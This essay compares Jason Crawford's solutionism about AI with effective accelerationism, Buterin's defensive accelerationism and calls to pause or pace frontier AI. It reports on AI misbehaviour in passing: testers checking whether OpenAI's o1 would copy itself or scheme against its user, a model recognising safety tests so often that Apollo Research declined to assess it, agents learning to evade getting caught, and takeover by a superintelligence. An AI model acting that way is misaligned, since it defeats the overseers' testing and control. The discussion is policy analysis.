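# Jason Crawford's solutionism compared with effective accelerationism, defensive accelerationism and calls to pause AI

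## What is solutionism, and what does Crawford say about AI?

Jason Crawford, a writer on the history of technology, calls his attitude solutionism, the view that the problems technology brings are real and that people can solve them. Since 2023 he has applied it to artificial intelligence, where it is one of several competing positions. Effective accelerationists (e/acc), an online movement that began in 2022, want AI companies to move as fast as they can with few restrictions. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed defensive accelerationism (d/acc), which would speed up technologies that protect people and spread power, ahead of those that favour attack or central control. Pause advocates want to halt development of the most capable AI systems until someone can show that they are safe.

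Crawford spent 18 years as a software engineer, engineering manager and startup founder, according to his biography on the *Jason Crawford* page of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. He then turned to writing a blog, The Roots of Progress, and in 2021 set up a nonprofit around it. In *Can a philosophy of progress make more possible* (2021), he told The Christian Science Monitor that its main goal was to inspire the next generation of scientists, engineers and founders. The nonprofit, now called the Roots of Progress Institute, runs a conference, a fellowship and a medical summer programme for high-school students.

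It belongs to the progress movement, or progress studies, a loose network of writers, founders and policy people who want more scientific, technological and economic progress. Clara Collier, in a dialogue with Crawford called *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*, traced the movement to a scene of "California techies crossed with wonky economists". She found the same roots in effective altruism (EA), which tries to do the most good by using evidence and calculation. Many of EA's members work on risks from AI. The two movements also shared funders. In *AMA* (2020), a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum, Crawford said his funders included Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and Jaan Tallinn. All three have also funded work on AI risk.

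### The word and its history

Crawford set out the idea in his essay *Why I'm a proud solutionist*, published in MIT Technology Review in July 2021. He complained that writers on technology sort one another into optimists and pessimists. Steven Pinker and Hans Rosling count as "New Optimists", and their critics accuse them of ignoring poverty and the danger of nuclear war. The economic historian Robert Gordon calls himself a prophet of pessimism. Crawford thinks it can be rational to be optimistic or pessimistic about a particular question, but that neither makes a good identity, because self-described optimists tend to dismiss problems and pessimists are slow to believe in solutions.

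Crawford's model of a solutionist is the physicist William Crookes, who warned the British Association for the Advancement of Science in 1898 that the British Isles might run out of food. Population was growing faster than farmland, higher yields needed nitrogen fertiliser, and the guano of Peru and the salts of the Chilean desert were running out. Crookes wanted people to take the threat seriously and chemists to solve it. About fifteen years later, the German chemical industry was making fertiliser from nitrogen in the air. Crawford later called the two attitudes he rejects "complacent optimism" and "defeatist pessimism".

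The longer statement is *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, a book that Crawford published online in instalments from July 2024 to October 2025. Techno-humanism is his view that science, technology and industry are good because they serve human well-being, not in themselves. In *Announcing The Techno-Humanist Manifesto* he stressed that the opinions were his own and not the institute's. MIT Press has agreed to publish a revised version. In *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto, wrapup and publishing announcement*, from December 2025, he expected it to come out in early 2027, and his personal site, *Jason Crawford*, still lists it as forthcoming.

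Crawford adopted a word that already had a bad reputation. Evgeny Morozov, a critic of Silicon Valley, had attacked solutionism in *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), and in the excerpt that Policy Options printed he calls it an "unabashedly pejorative term" borrowed from architecture and urban planning. He objected to the habit of recasting messy social situations as neat problems with computable answers. Crawford partly answers this criticism in the manifesto's chapter on solutionism, which Freethink ran as *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve*. There he rejects "techno-solutionism", the belief that every problem has a technological answer. For example, roads became safer through seat belts and air bags, but also through driving licences, lessons and moral campaigns against drunk driving.

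Morozov, though, said his complaint went beyond technological fixes. He thought solutionists often misjudge what counts as a problem, and that some of the inefficiency and ambiguity they want to remove is good for people. Crawford's distinction doesn't address this objection. That hardly matters for a buggy control system in a power plant, since nobody would call the bugs good. It matters more when the question is which decisions people should hand to a machine.

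A reader of The Roots of Progress had a milder worry, that the word "solution" implies a problem can be fixed once and for all. But Crawford, following the physicist David Deutsch, holds that every solution creates new problems. He asks whether the new problem is a better one to have and whether people can solve it in turn.

### Safety as engineering

Crawford defines a solutionist as someone who investigates at the first hint of trouble, measures and monitors the problem, and then prevents, reduces or cures it. Most of the chapter is history, with cases in which engineers and scientists did work that he thinks is usually credited to activists and lawmakers. For example, in the early 1890s American fire insurers were losing money on buildings they had thought safe, because of faulty electrical goods and wiring. The insurers sponsored Underwriters' Laboratories (UL) to write standards and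 test products. In one test, a ten-cent toaster was set on a pine board and was in flames within six minutes. By 1923 UL was labelling over half a billion items a year.

Crawford calls the outside organisations that test new AI models the Underwriters' Laboratories of AI. His example is OpenAI's o1. Testers checked whether it would help with crimes or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, whether it could carry out cyberattacks or copy itself to another system, and whether it would scheme against its user. The comparison is a little generous, because fire insurers had a record of claims to learn from, while the disasters that people fear most from AI have none. Fire insurers also had their own money at stake, and buyers paid more for a product with the label.

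Law also mattered more in these cases than Crawford's emphasis suggests. Car makers began the intense exhaust research that led to the catalytic converter after California and the federal government had required drastic cuts in emissions. Crawford acknowledges this, but he expects governments to deal with problems that have already arisen and relies on researchers at the frontier for prevention. In his best precedent, some of the scientists developing recombinant DNA techniques called for a voluntary moratorium on the experiments they considered hazardous. The moratorium was to last until experts could meet at Asilomar in 1975 and agree on safety procedures for each level of risk. Crawford praises that halt, though he opposes one for AI.

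He also says that solutionism involves no trade-off between safety and progress, because safety is part of progress. Later in the same chapter he grants that drugs would reach the market faster if nobody tested them. The two statements are consistent only because he measures progress in healthy lives, not in the number of new drugs. So speed and safety do compete, and by progress he means the best mix of the two. That seems a sensible definition, but it doesn't specify how much speed to give up for safety.

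### The plea of June 2023

Crawford made the case for AI in *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, an essay on The Roots of Progress. He addressed it to people who favour technology and are tempted to answer predictions of doom by denying the risk.

Crawford points out that fire, plague, famine and shipwreck used to kill people suddenly at any age, and that science and institutions have since made life much safer. He concludes that believers in progress should be as proud of safety as of wealth, and as dissatisfied when safety stops improving as when wealth stops growing.

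Early cars had no seat belts or turn signals, some X-ray technicians lost their hands to radiation damage, and companies sold untested drugs. People found the causes and fixed them. This worked, but only after someone had died. Over the 20th century the public came to expect tests before a product went on sale. Crawford thinks this is rational, because one more hazard made little difference when cholera or a mine collapse could kill you any day, but it makes a large difference in a safe society. Work on AI risk while the products were still chatbots and image generators fits this trend.

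Crawford writes that safety concerns have also done harm by stunting nuclear power, delaying lifesaving treatments and stopping useful clinical trials. They attract a "bootleggers and Baptists" coalition, in which people with sincere worries and firms that want to block competitors push for the same rule. In the 1820s, before any passenger locomotive service existed, one British commentator hoped that Parliament would limit trains to eight or nine miles an hour. Crawford wants to keep safety culture but reform it. He thinks AI safety matters even if machines have no goals of their own, because ordinary bugs could cause a disaster if software runs planes, factories and financial markets.

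Crawford's last argument, which he calls secondary, is political. He argues that people who dismiss real risks lose credibility. The public is already worried and will adopt some programme, so he thinks those who want AI development to continue should offer one that allows it. He thought the United States had not yet chosen between two paths. A new agency might require proof of safety before approving any system, which could stall progress for decades, as had happened with nuclear power. Or regulators could follow the Department of Transportation's plan for self-driving cars, under which companies were deploying the technology cautiously and in small steps.

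### Who wants no safety?

The sharpest objection came from a reader who agreed with much of the essay but asked, in the comments on The Roots of Progress, who wanted no safety at all. Even the keenest supporters of AI, the reader wrote, object only to safety measures that are excessive, badly timed or of the wrong kind. The reader argued that language models in 2023 were not superhuman and controlled almost nothing, that nobody could foresee the details of good safety measures, and that developers could improve their controls as they went along. If everyone waited for guaranteed alignment (AI that reliably pursues the goals people intend), the reader added, nothing would ever proceed.

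Crawford conceded that he should perhaps have said that many people see *concern* about safety as the enemy. He also agreed that centralising control of AI, over-regulating it or pausing it would be bad. In another exchange, he argued that containment structures and other safety engineering were part of the reason nobody died at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that had a partial meltdown in 1979. He thought the mistake was a review-and-approval system that gave regulators no incentive to weigh costs against benefits. He wanted safety engineering for AI, but without an approval agency.

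This answers the reader about what kind of safety is needed, but hardly about how much or when. Two people can agree to "be more proactive" and still disagree about whether a given model needs a week of tests or a year. According to the manifesto chapter, Congress required safety tests for drugs in 1938, and scientists at the Food and Drug Administration then needed two decades to work out how to run them, including how many animals to use, of which species, and for how long. So the reader was right that nobody can write the full set of tests in advance. But the history also favours Crawford, because somebody has to start long before the tests are good.

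The nuclear example also weakens the political argument. Even if the industry's safety engineering was as good as Crawford says, it did not prevent the approval system he deplores. Offering a safety plan may still be the best strategy for supporters of AI, but his main example gives little reason to expect it to work.

Other readers objected on different grounds. One took the question of how "we" develop safe AI to imply central planning, and Crawford replied that he neither intended nor expected a centralised effort. Another thought he was addressing the wrong dispute, because talk of future catastrophe was drawing attention from harms already under way, such as the theft of artists' work, biased systems and the concentration of power in a few companies. The essay contains almost nothing about those harms. Crawford later identified e/acc as a movement that wants no safety, and wrote a separate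 essay against it.

### Four ways to picture the danger

In March 2023, three months before the plea, Crawford sorted the risks of AI in *Four lenses on AI risks* by comparing AI to four things people already know.

AI can be seen as software, in which case it will have bugs. It will have more than most programs because developers train it instead of designing it, and so understand it poorly. Testing will find some of these bugs, but others will appear only once the system is in use. AI can also be seen as a complex system like the financial system, which can look stable and then collapse with little warning.

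An AI that acts as an agent raises what economists call the principal–agent problem, in which someone acting on your behalf may have other aims. An employee may chase a bonus at the company's expense, and a demagogue may claim to represent the people while seeking power. Some agents learn to avoid getting caught instead of following the rules. The chatbots of early 2023 did not pursue goals on their own, but Crawford thought that systems that did were inevitable. Societies restrain human agents with laws, reputation and checks on power. As a minimum standard for AI, he proposed giving it no more power or freedom than a human would get, and at least as much scrutiny.

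Crawford's darkest comparison is with a more advanced culture or a more intelligent species, such as the Western empires that overran other societies or the early humans who came to dominate the Earth. At best, AI would assimilate people or keep them like pets; at worst, it would exterminate them or drive them extinct through neglect. He treats this as the principal–agent problem with an agent far stronger than its principal. That strength also limits his minimum standard, since courts and reputations restrain people partly because no individual can overpower everyone else. He wrote that how much someone worries about existential risk (the extinction of humanity or the permanent ruin of its prospects) probably depends on whether these scenarios look far-fetched or obvious to them. He did not say how they looked to him, and he admitted that he had no solutions yet for any of the four.

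### How the view developed

Crawford had said more in an undated exchange on the Progress Forum, which seems to predate the 2023 essays and is collected in *All of James Babcock's Comments + Replies*. Babcock asked about "hard takeoff", the idea that an AI could improve itself too fast for people to react. Crawford called AI safety a real issue, and mostly a job for those who build and deploy the technology. He found hard takeoff extremely difficult to reason about. He could not rule it out, but it seemed impossible for anyone to predict or control. He thought it more likely that AI would gradually take over trading, factories, power plants and vehicles, then fail in a situation unlike anything in its training. The failure would spread through the whole economy and make the Great Depression "look like a picnic". In the terms of the 2023 essays, he was much more worried about software and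 complex systems than about a rival species.

On the hopeful side, Crawford predicted in July 2025 that humanity would step up into management, with people setting goals and judging results while AI did the tasks. He made the prediction in the first part of the manifesto's eighth chapter, which Freethink titled *AI can dramatically expand human agency*. By the newsletter *Links and short notes, 2026-02-20* (2026), he had added a further step, from management "eventually to governance".

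That newsletter also has his clearest recent remarks on misalignment, the case in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper by researchers at Anthropic, had suggested that powerful models might fail incoherently, as in an industrial accident, more often than by relentlessly pursuing a wrong goal. This was close to the catastrophe Crawford had described to Babcock, and he agreed that people had underrated the risk of such accidents. But he doubted that the finding would hold, because developers were rapidly making AI more coherent. Since a more coherent system is better able to optimise for the wrong goal, he considered the classic misalignment scenario no less worrying than before.

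Crawford had earlier set hard takeoff aside as too speculative, but he later did not accept new evidence as a reason to dismiss misalignment. This is only limited evidence that he changed his mind. "No less worrying than before" doesn't show how worried he was before, and misalignment differs from hard takeoff, since an AI can have the wrong goals without any sudden leap in ability.

Crawford also reported a problem with testing, which solutionism relies on heavily. The safety organisation Apollo Research had declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because the model so often showed signs of recognising that it was being tested. A model that recognises a test could behave differently during it, a problem UL never faced when testing toasters. Chris Painter, who works on preparing for advanced AI, warned that "the water might boil before we can get the thermometer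 in", and Crawford used the line as a heading.

In March 2026 Crawford, in *The Roots of Progress*, described six weeks of building software with Claude Code, an AI coding agent, and saw the experience as confirming his forecast. He had become the product manager, and with three or four agents working, he spent all his time reviewing their output and deciding what came next. He expected teams of agents to work like a complete software firm within about a year, and he expected a similar change in law, accounting and business consulting. His account also suggests that managing agents takes expertise. His first app grew buggy before he realised that the agent had not been writing automated tests, a basic practice in software development. He could correct this because he had spent almost twenty years in technology, and he thought that users without such experience would struggle to build anything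 complex.

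## How does solutionism differ from the two accelerationist movements?

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) began on Twitter in May 2022, when Guillaume Verdon, founder and chief executive of Extropic, announced it under the name Beff Jezos. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* reports that several people replied by asking what e/acc was. In his own writing, Verdon answers that question more fully than Crawford later gave the movement credit for.

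### The e/acc argument

The pseudonymous Beff Jezos and bayeslord set out the theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (July 2022). They start from Jeremy England's work on "dissipative adaptation", in which, they write, matter with energy flowing through it rearranges itself to capture more of that energy and uses it to preserve and copy its structure. From a theorem in statistical physics they infer that the universe exponentially favours futures in which matter has captured more free energy (energy that can do work) and turned it into entropy. On this view, evolution is a special case, because things that copy themselves use up energy faster. Intelligence is the same process on a shorter timescale, since it lets an organism find patterns that lead to resources.

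Verdon and bayeslord describe companies and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. They argue that capitalism is a form of intelligence because it sends resources to those that are useful to civilisation. They also cite Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, by which a population's average fitness rises faster the more its members differ in fitness. They conclude that society should protect variety and experiment, which they say regulation suppresses. In their view, regulators have poor information and crude models of a chaotic system, and corruption at the top harms everything below it. They think the free market should find the uses of new technologies.

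Effective accelerationism aims to follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations, whatever they are made of. Verdon calls himself a post-humanist and thinks intelligence will have to leave biology behind to spread to the stars. He and bayeslord use the same reasoning to answer people who are alarmed by AI. They argue that higher intelligence will win because it is better at finding resources. They see no need to worry about a universe of clever machines with no inner life, because such machines would lose out to conscious ones. They also argue that humans would not exist if every species had feared its successors.

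The physics supports much less of this than it seems to. Thermodynamics gives the direction of a change but not its speed, and e/acc is mostly a view about speed. Nor is something good just because nature tends toward it. One reader of the notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat your mother's cancer because the nitrogen and phosphorus in her body could feed younger living things. Fisher's theorem is also awkward for e/acc to rely on, because average fitness rises when the less fit leave fewer descendants. That is tolerable when the less fit are failed start-ups, but people who fear AI think they might be humans, and Verdon and bayeslord don't rule that out.

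The effective accelerationists' case for markets can be made without their claims about physics. It resembles Friedrich Hayek's argument, which Crawford accepts, that no central planner can gather what millions of people know. In his exchange with Clara Collier, Crawford described the progress movement as "much more Hayekian" than effective altruism because it would let many people try things and see what works.

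Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, presented a friendlier version of effective accelerationism to a wider public in October 2023. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) lists the accounts of Beff Jezos and bayeslord first among his "patron saints", but he leaves out the thermodynamics and insists that the machines work for people. He calls AI a universal problem solver that could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and friendly fire in war. He therefore argues, in his best-known claim, that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he calls preventable deaths of this kind a form of murder.

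If the technology works, delaying it means that people die who could have been saved, and neither Crawford nor Buterin disputes this. But Andreessen counts only the people whom faster AI would save. A drug released two years early may cure patients or poison them, and nobody knows which until someone tests it. Andreessen has little patience for questions about safety. He describes a sixty-year campaign of demoralisation against technology under the heading "The Enemy", and lists "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "risk management" among its names.

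### Memes and vibes

Crawford responded to e/acc in *Neither EA nor e/acc is what we need to build the future*, an undated essay on The Roots of Progress from just after the fight over OpenAI's leadership in November 2023. He begins by explaining why he understands people who had turned against effective altruism (EA). Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had claimed to act on EA principles, so FTX's collapse linked the movement to fraud. Then, as Crawford read events, members of OpenAI's board had been willing to destroy the company because of a general feeling that it was moving too fast. A philosophy meant to prevent catastrophes seemed to be causing them. Crawford also found EA's constant attention to extinction exhausting.

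Crawford likes the mood of e/acc, which he considers bold, ambitious and made for people who build things, but he finds little in it beyond "memes and vibes". The future that he and the accelerationists want will raise hard questions about risk, safety and governance, which he thinks only a philosophy can answer. As in his June 2023 plea, he argues that a fearful public won't accept a cavalier approach and, more important to him, that safety is part of progress. He asks for serious people to lead, and names several, including Eli Dourado in policy and Casey Handmer in energy.

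After readers responded, Crawford added three corrections. He said he had criticised effective altruism (EA) only to explain the backlash, and had not meant to argue against it or against concern about existential risk. He also said his reading of the OpenAI dispute might be wrong. Finally, he had quoted the investor Jaan Tallinn, one of his early funders, as doubting companies run on EA's philosophy, but on a closer reading Tallinn seemed to be criticising schemes in which companies govern themselves. Crawford treats this as a small matter of attribution, but Tallinn's criticism is relevant to Crawford's own view, which relies heavily on developers and voluntary testing to prevent harm.

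The 2022 e/acc notes present a continuous argument from physics to regulation, even if some of the steps are weak. "Memes and vibes" is therefore a poor description of them, though it may fit what Crawford was seeing on social media. On the page for his podcast episode about the movement, the investor Joe Lonsdale, a sympathiser, likewise calls e/acc "a cohesive framework" that happened to spread through memes.

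E/acc's founders do answer the questions that Crawford says need answers. They would leave governance to markets, and they expect the better intelligence to prevail. Crawford could have made a stronger objection if he had quoted this. He values technology because it serves human well-being, while Verdon and bayeslord value intelligence in any material. This difference is inferred from the two sets of writings, but it supports a more fundamental objection than the charge that e/acc lacks a philosophy. E/acc has a philosophy on this point, and a humanist would object to it.

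Andreessen is harder to separate from Crawford. He writes that more technology can solve any material problem, whether nature or technology caused it, which sounds a lot like solutionism. Both men admire David Deutsch. But Crawford rejects the belief that every problem has a technological answer, and his heroes include fire insurers who hired engineers to test the safety of products such as toasters. Much of their work would count as risk management, which Andreessen criticizes.

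### Buterin's alternative

Vitalik Buterin replied to Andreessen's manifesto six weeks later in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He agrees that technology has done enormous good, but he thinks its direction matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit will not find the right direction by itself. He points out that the ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and that solar panels improved because people worried about the climate and paid for research. In a passage consistent with Crawford's views, he writes that one generation of technology often causes a problem that the next one fixes, but only when people make the effort.

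The "d" in d/acc stands for defence, decentralisation, democracy and differential. Buterin starts with defence, distinguishing technologies that make it easier to attack people from those that make it easier to protect them. He argues that free and democratic government does best where protection is easy. Switzerland could leave most power to its cantons because mountains kept invaders out. On the Eurasian steppe, where nothing stopped a cavalry army, people had to conquer or be conquered. Buterin wants technology to provide the kind of protection that mountains gave the Swiss, without relying on a central authority. The history is suggestive at best, since Albania and North Korea are also mountainous and both have been dictatorships.

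"Differential" refers to differential technology development, an idea from EA writing: people should steer which technologies arrive first, so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. Buterin sorts the protective ones into four kinds:

- Physical defence, by which he mostly means infrastructure that keeps working in a disaster. He expects broken supply chains to kill more people in a nuclear war than the bombs would.
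- Biological defence, such as air filtering, early detection of epidemics and vaccines that people can make locally.
- Cyber defence, against attackers everyone can recognise as attackers. Secure chips in phones and cryptographic proofs of identity belong here.
- Information defence, where people disagree about who is lying. His favourite example is Community Notes on Twitter, which shows corrections that users from across the political spectrum approve.

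Buterin treats AI as an exception among technologies. People feared the printing press, the telephone and the aeroplane, and each time the pessimists were, on balance, wrong. But he thinks AI is more like the rise of humans over other primates, because it is a new kind of mind that may overtake ours. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would have reason to gather resources and protect itself whatever its goal, and humans could be in its way. Even a friendly one might keep people as pets. He also worries about how human rulers could use AI. If software lets 500 employees serve 100 million customers, it might let 500 officials, or even five, control a country.

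Buterin's preferred solution is for people to merge with machines gradually, starting with AI tools that people guide constantly and moving on to brain–computer interfaces. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen admired Buterin's essay as a serious attempt at differential development. But he pointed out that chess computers have long been far better than people without taking over the world championship, so greater ability need not bring control. He also noted that Buterin abandons profit as a guide without saying how markets should change.

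Crawford compares AI to a more intelligent species in one of his four lenses, but his practical proposals mostly draw on the examples of electrical goods, drugs and cars. Buterin builds his whole policy around the possibility that AI is unlike any of these products. This seems to be the main difference between them, and it explains why Buterin was willing to go much further in his next essay.

### Liability and a limit on computing

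Buterin's critics in AI safety argued that his programme would take too long. Defensive technology might be enough if superintelligence were fifty years away, they said, but if it was perhaps six years away, somebody also had to slow the dangerous work. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) called this the most compelling argument against his first essay and proposed two responses.

Buterin's milder proposal is legal liability for damage. He would start with users, because they decide what an AI does, and he thinks the threat of a lawsuit would push companies to sell tools that stay under a person's control. Individual users may not have enough money to pay for a catastrophe, so he would extend liability to the companies that develop AI or offer it as a service. His most unusual idea is to make the owners of equipment liable if an AI hijacks it to do serious harm, which would give a hospital or power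 company good reason to fix its security beforehand. He prefers liability to a rule like California's failed bill SB-1047, which picked out models by their training cost, because such a threshold becomes outdated quickly. But liability would not restrain armies, which he considers the most likely source of a disaster.

If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Manufacturers could fit industrial AI hardware with a secure chip that lets it run only with weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. The signatures would authorise every machine or none, so nobody could exempt a favoured company or an army. The scheme would not cover consumer laptops. Buterin thinks that having this ability would do developers little harm until someone used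 it.

Buterin presents this scheme as a way of buying time. He expects laptops to be able to do in about five years what supercomputers can do now, so the world would need to spend the pause building defences. The scheme is also hard to reconcile with decentralisation, because any one of the three bodies could stop most of the world's AI by withholding its signature. Buterin had warned of this danger in 2024, when he told Rob Wiblin in *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI* that enforcing a pause would probably take something like global government, and that people would then fight to use it for other ends. Because the design is all-or-nothing, the bodies couldn't play favourites, but they could still switch everything off for bad reasons.

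Buterin has kept to this position since. When US Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to data centre construction in December 2025, Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call* reported that Buterin would rather build the emergency switch than slow AI immediately. In a16z crypto's podcast episode *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, he and Verdon argued over whether anyone can steer acceleration. Andreessen's firm reposted the episode in April 2026 as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?*

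Buterin most recently criticised "Plan C", under which safety-minded laboratories would take a lead over less trusted ones and then push for a worldwide halt. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands*, from 1 December 2026, reported his fear that such a race would breed mistrust even among the careful laboratories. He wanted more defensive capacity and wider access to models that anyone can download. Four days later, EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* described a new essay in which he answers the blogger Scott Alexander and adds international oversight to these proposals. He now puts more emphasis on the concentration of power, though he had already raised that worry in the first essay.

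### Can anyone steer technology?

Buterin does not mention Crawford in his essays of 2023 and 2025, and Crawford does not mention Buterin or d/acc in his essay on e/acc or his exchange with Collier. Any comparison therefore has to rest on what each man has written separately. They do have acquaintances in common. Buterin thanked Tallinn and Dourado for comments on *My techno-optimism*, and in November 2024 he and Dourado sat on the *d/acc closing panel* (2024) at Devcon, a conference for Ethereum developers.

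In a June 2024 exchange with Crawford, Collier raised differential technology development. She suspected that the progress movement saw only a choice between progress and no progress. Crawford denied this, saying that people can and should steer which technologies they create. But he asked how, in practice, anyone could know in advance which technologies would do more good than harm, or which programmes would produce the right kind. He had heard many people recommend steering in the abstract, but few work out what to do in a particular field. Without that detail, he said, the idea "quickly slides into generic calls to slow, pause, or halt progress", and he thought this was happening in AI.

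Collier replied that the idea came from the opposite worry. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term, thought bans would fail, so steering was the alternative. Collier then gave examples of work already under way. The biologist Kevin Esvelt worked on security for machines that make DNA, monitoring wastewater for viruses, and germicidal light. AI researchers were designing better safety tests and ways to get useful work out of models they could not fully trust.

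Crawford has a good reply in Bostrom's essay, though. As Collier mentioned, Bostrom thought the world might need to build advanced AI *faster* to protect people from self-replicating nanotechnology. Anyone who had acted on that forecast would have sped up the technology that many of Bostrom's readers now fear most. But Collier's examples don't depend on such a forecast. Wastewater monitoring is useful whether the next virus comes from a farm or a laboratory. Choosing what to speed up seems much easier than choosing what to hold back, and Crawford's objection applies mainly to the latter.

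Buterin's history fits Crawford's warning only partly. He began with differential development and thirteen months later proposed a plan for shutting off nearly all AI hardware. But he specified how much to shut off, for how long and by what mechanism, and he opposed Sanders's halt, so "generic" does not describe his position. Crawford would probably still reject the plan, because he told Collier that nobody should license AI chips, and requiring three signatures a week for a chip is close to licensing it.

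They barely differ on protective technology. Crawford's plan for AI included hardening the world against pandemics and cyberattacks, "whether those dangers come from AI or not". He and EA both favor far-UVC, a short-wavelength ultraviolet light that can kill germs in the air of a room, but for different reasons. Crawford told Collier that he couldn't wait for people to get it working and "basically eliminate respiratory disease". Collier said EA was interested in stopping a future pandemic, especially an engineered one. She had once told friends that the progress movement would like far-UVC because ordinary colds and flu keep so many people off work, and about two days later Crawford tweeted exactly that.

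Buterin had already funded research on far-UVC lamps through Balvi, a fund that grew out of a windfall of cryptocurrency he received in 2021 and required its projects to be open source. He cares about pandemics too, but he also likes that cleaner air protects people without lockdowns or mandates. So three groups can support the research for different reasons without first settling how dangerous AI is.

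An e/acc supporter would have no reason to object to the lamps either, but Verdon and bayeslord would leave it to the market to find a use for them. Buterin thinks that hasn't been enough. He told Wiblin in 2024 that everyone who thinks about the subject agrees every room should have air filters or ultraviolet light, yet hardly anyone was installing them. He estimated that getting several such technologies ready would take no more than about five billion dollars of government money. Clean air helps everyone in a room, including people who didn't pay for it, so private buyers will tend to buy too little. Crawford's solutionism has much more room for government spending of this kind than a strict reading of the e/acc notes does. He told Collier that some in his movement wanted an "Operation Warp Speed for everything", after the American programme that hurried Covid vaccines into use.

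## Why does Crawford oppose a pause, and what do its advocates answer?

When Crawford complained to Collier about calls to halt AI, he grouped together demands that differ a good deal in what they would stop and for how long. The demands have become more different since then, and his arguments work much better against some than against others.

### From a six-month pause to pacing

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, but none did.

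PauseAI, a campaign group, asks for far more. Holly Elmore, who runs its American branch, explained the demand in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting*. She wants an indefinite worldwide halt on the most capable models, which cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, but would let safety research continue. She thinks the halt might reasonably last a century. PauseAI was still campaigning for a treaty in 2026, according to *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*.

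Other campaigners want to ban only superintelligence. A 2025 statement with over 50,000 signatories, printed in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, calls for prohibiting superintelligence development until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. Reason reported in November 2026 that the bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits and pause advanced AI development (*Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*).

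The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would delay superintelligence until 2040, though its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers." Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group's plan depends on a verified slowdown by the United States and China, with companies open about everything except the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

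Later that month more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI development speeds up, without stopping development. The letter, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Like Buterin's emergency limit on hardware, these tools would be built now and used only if necessary. In Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had talked to many of the signatories, says "they don't want a pause". In September the sponsors of three state AI laws went further, urging the laboratories to agree on a pacing framework immediately in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026).

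Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, then proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside laboratories, and let the government block risky training. It would also make laboratories wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

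### What Crawford would accept

In 2024, Crawford told Collier he wanted thorough testing of models before release, monitoring once they were in use, and advance planning through "something like responsible scaling policies". He also wanted to harden the world against pandemics and cyberattacks.

Crawford opposed new government agencies for AI, especially any that had to review and approve systems before release. He also opposed licences for AI chips, chip clusters or training runs, and a "draconian global tracking regime" to enforce them. He feared that some of these rules would slow or stop progress, and that others would require a frightening amount of government surveillance.

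A responsible scaling policy is a company's published promise to add safeguards as its models become more capable, and to stop if the safeguards can't keep up. By accepting such policies, Crawford already accepts a kind of pause, provided that the company calls it. In August 2026 Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, quoting such promises from all three and telling them that the time to stop had come. The blogger thezvi reprinted the letter in *The Pacing of the Frontier* and added that OpenAI had just invoked its own "critical" threshold for a model called Astra. OpenAI locked the model down but had no interest in an extended pause.

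Elmore thinks these policies are better than nothing, because the public can hold a company to what it has said. But the policies aren't binding, and Crawford's list includes no remedy if a company breaks them.

A year earlier, he had discussed some other tools on a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, which published the six-month letter. *Jason Crawford on Progress and Risks from AI* (2023) covered slowing down specific technologies, as well as insurance, subsidies and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws) for AI risk. Insurance would suit his general view, since fire insurers paid for the product testing he admires. An insurer can charge a reckless company more without the company needing anyone's permission to operate.

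Crawford's preferences had changed little by February 2026, when he reprinted in his newsletter a call by Séb Krier for better computer security, wastewater monitoring and stronger laboratory safety. Under the heading "AI regulation that kills creativity", he also reprinted Dean Ball's complaint about a proposed New York bill that would have made estate agents who use AI write an impact assessment every year. Opposing such a bill evidently doesn't stop someone from wanting a brake on the most powerful models. Five months later Ball, by then at OpenAI, signed "Pacing the Frontier" and said it would be negligent not to have a plan for slowing down.

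### Nuclear power and aeroplanes

Crawford's main historical reason for distrusting approval agencies is nuclear power, which he cited in his 2023 plea. In their exchange, Collier raised the precedent herself and conceded most of it. She called American overregulation of nuclear power a terrible mistake and traced it to reasonable fears about weapons and fallout that spread to power stations. She said she could easily see her own side making the same kind of mistake with AI.

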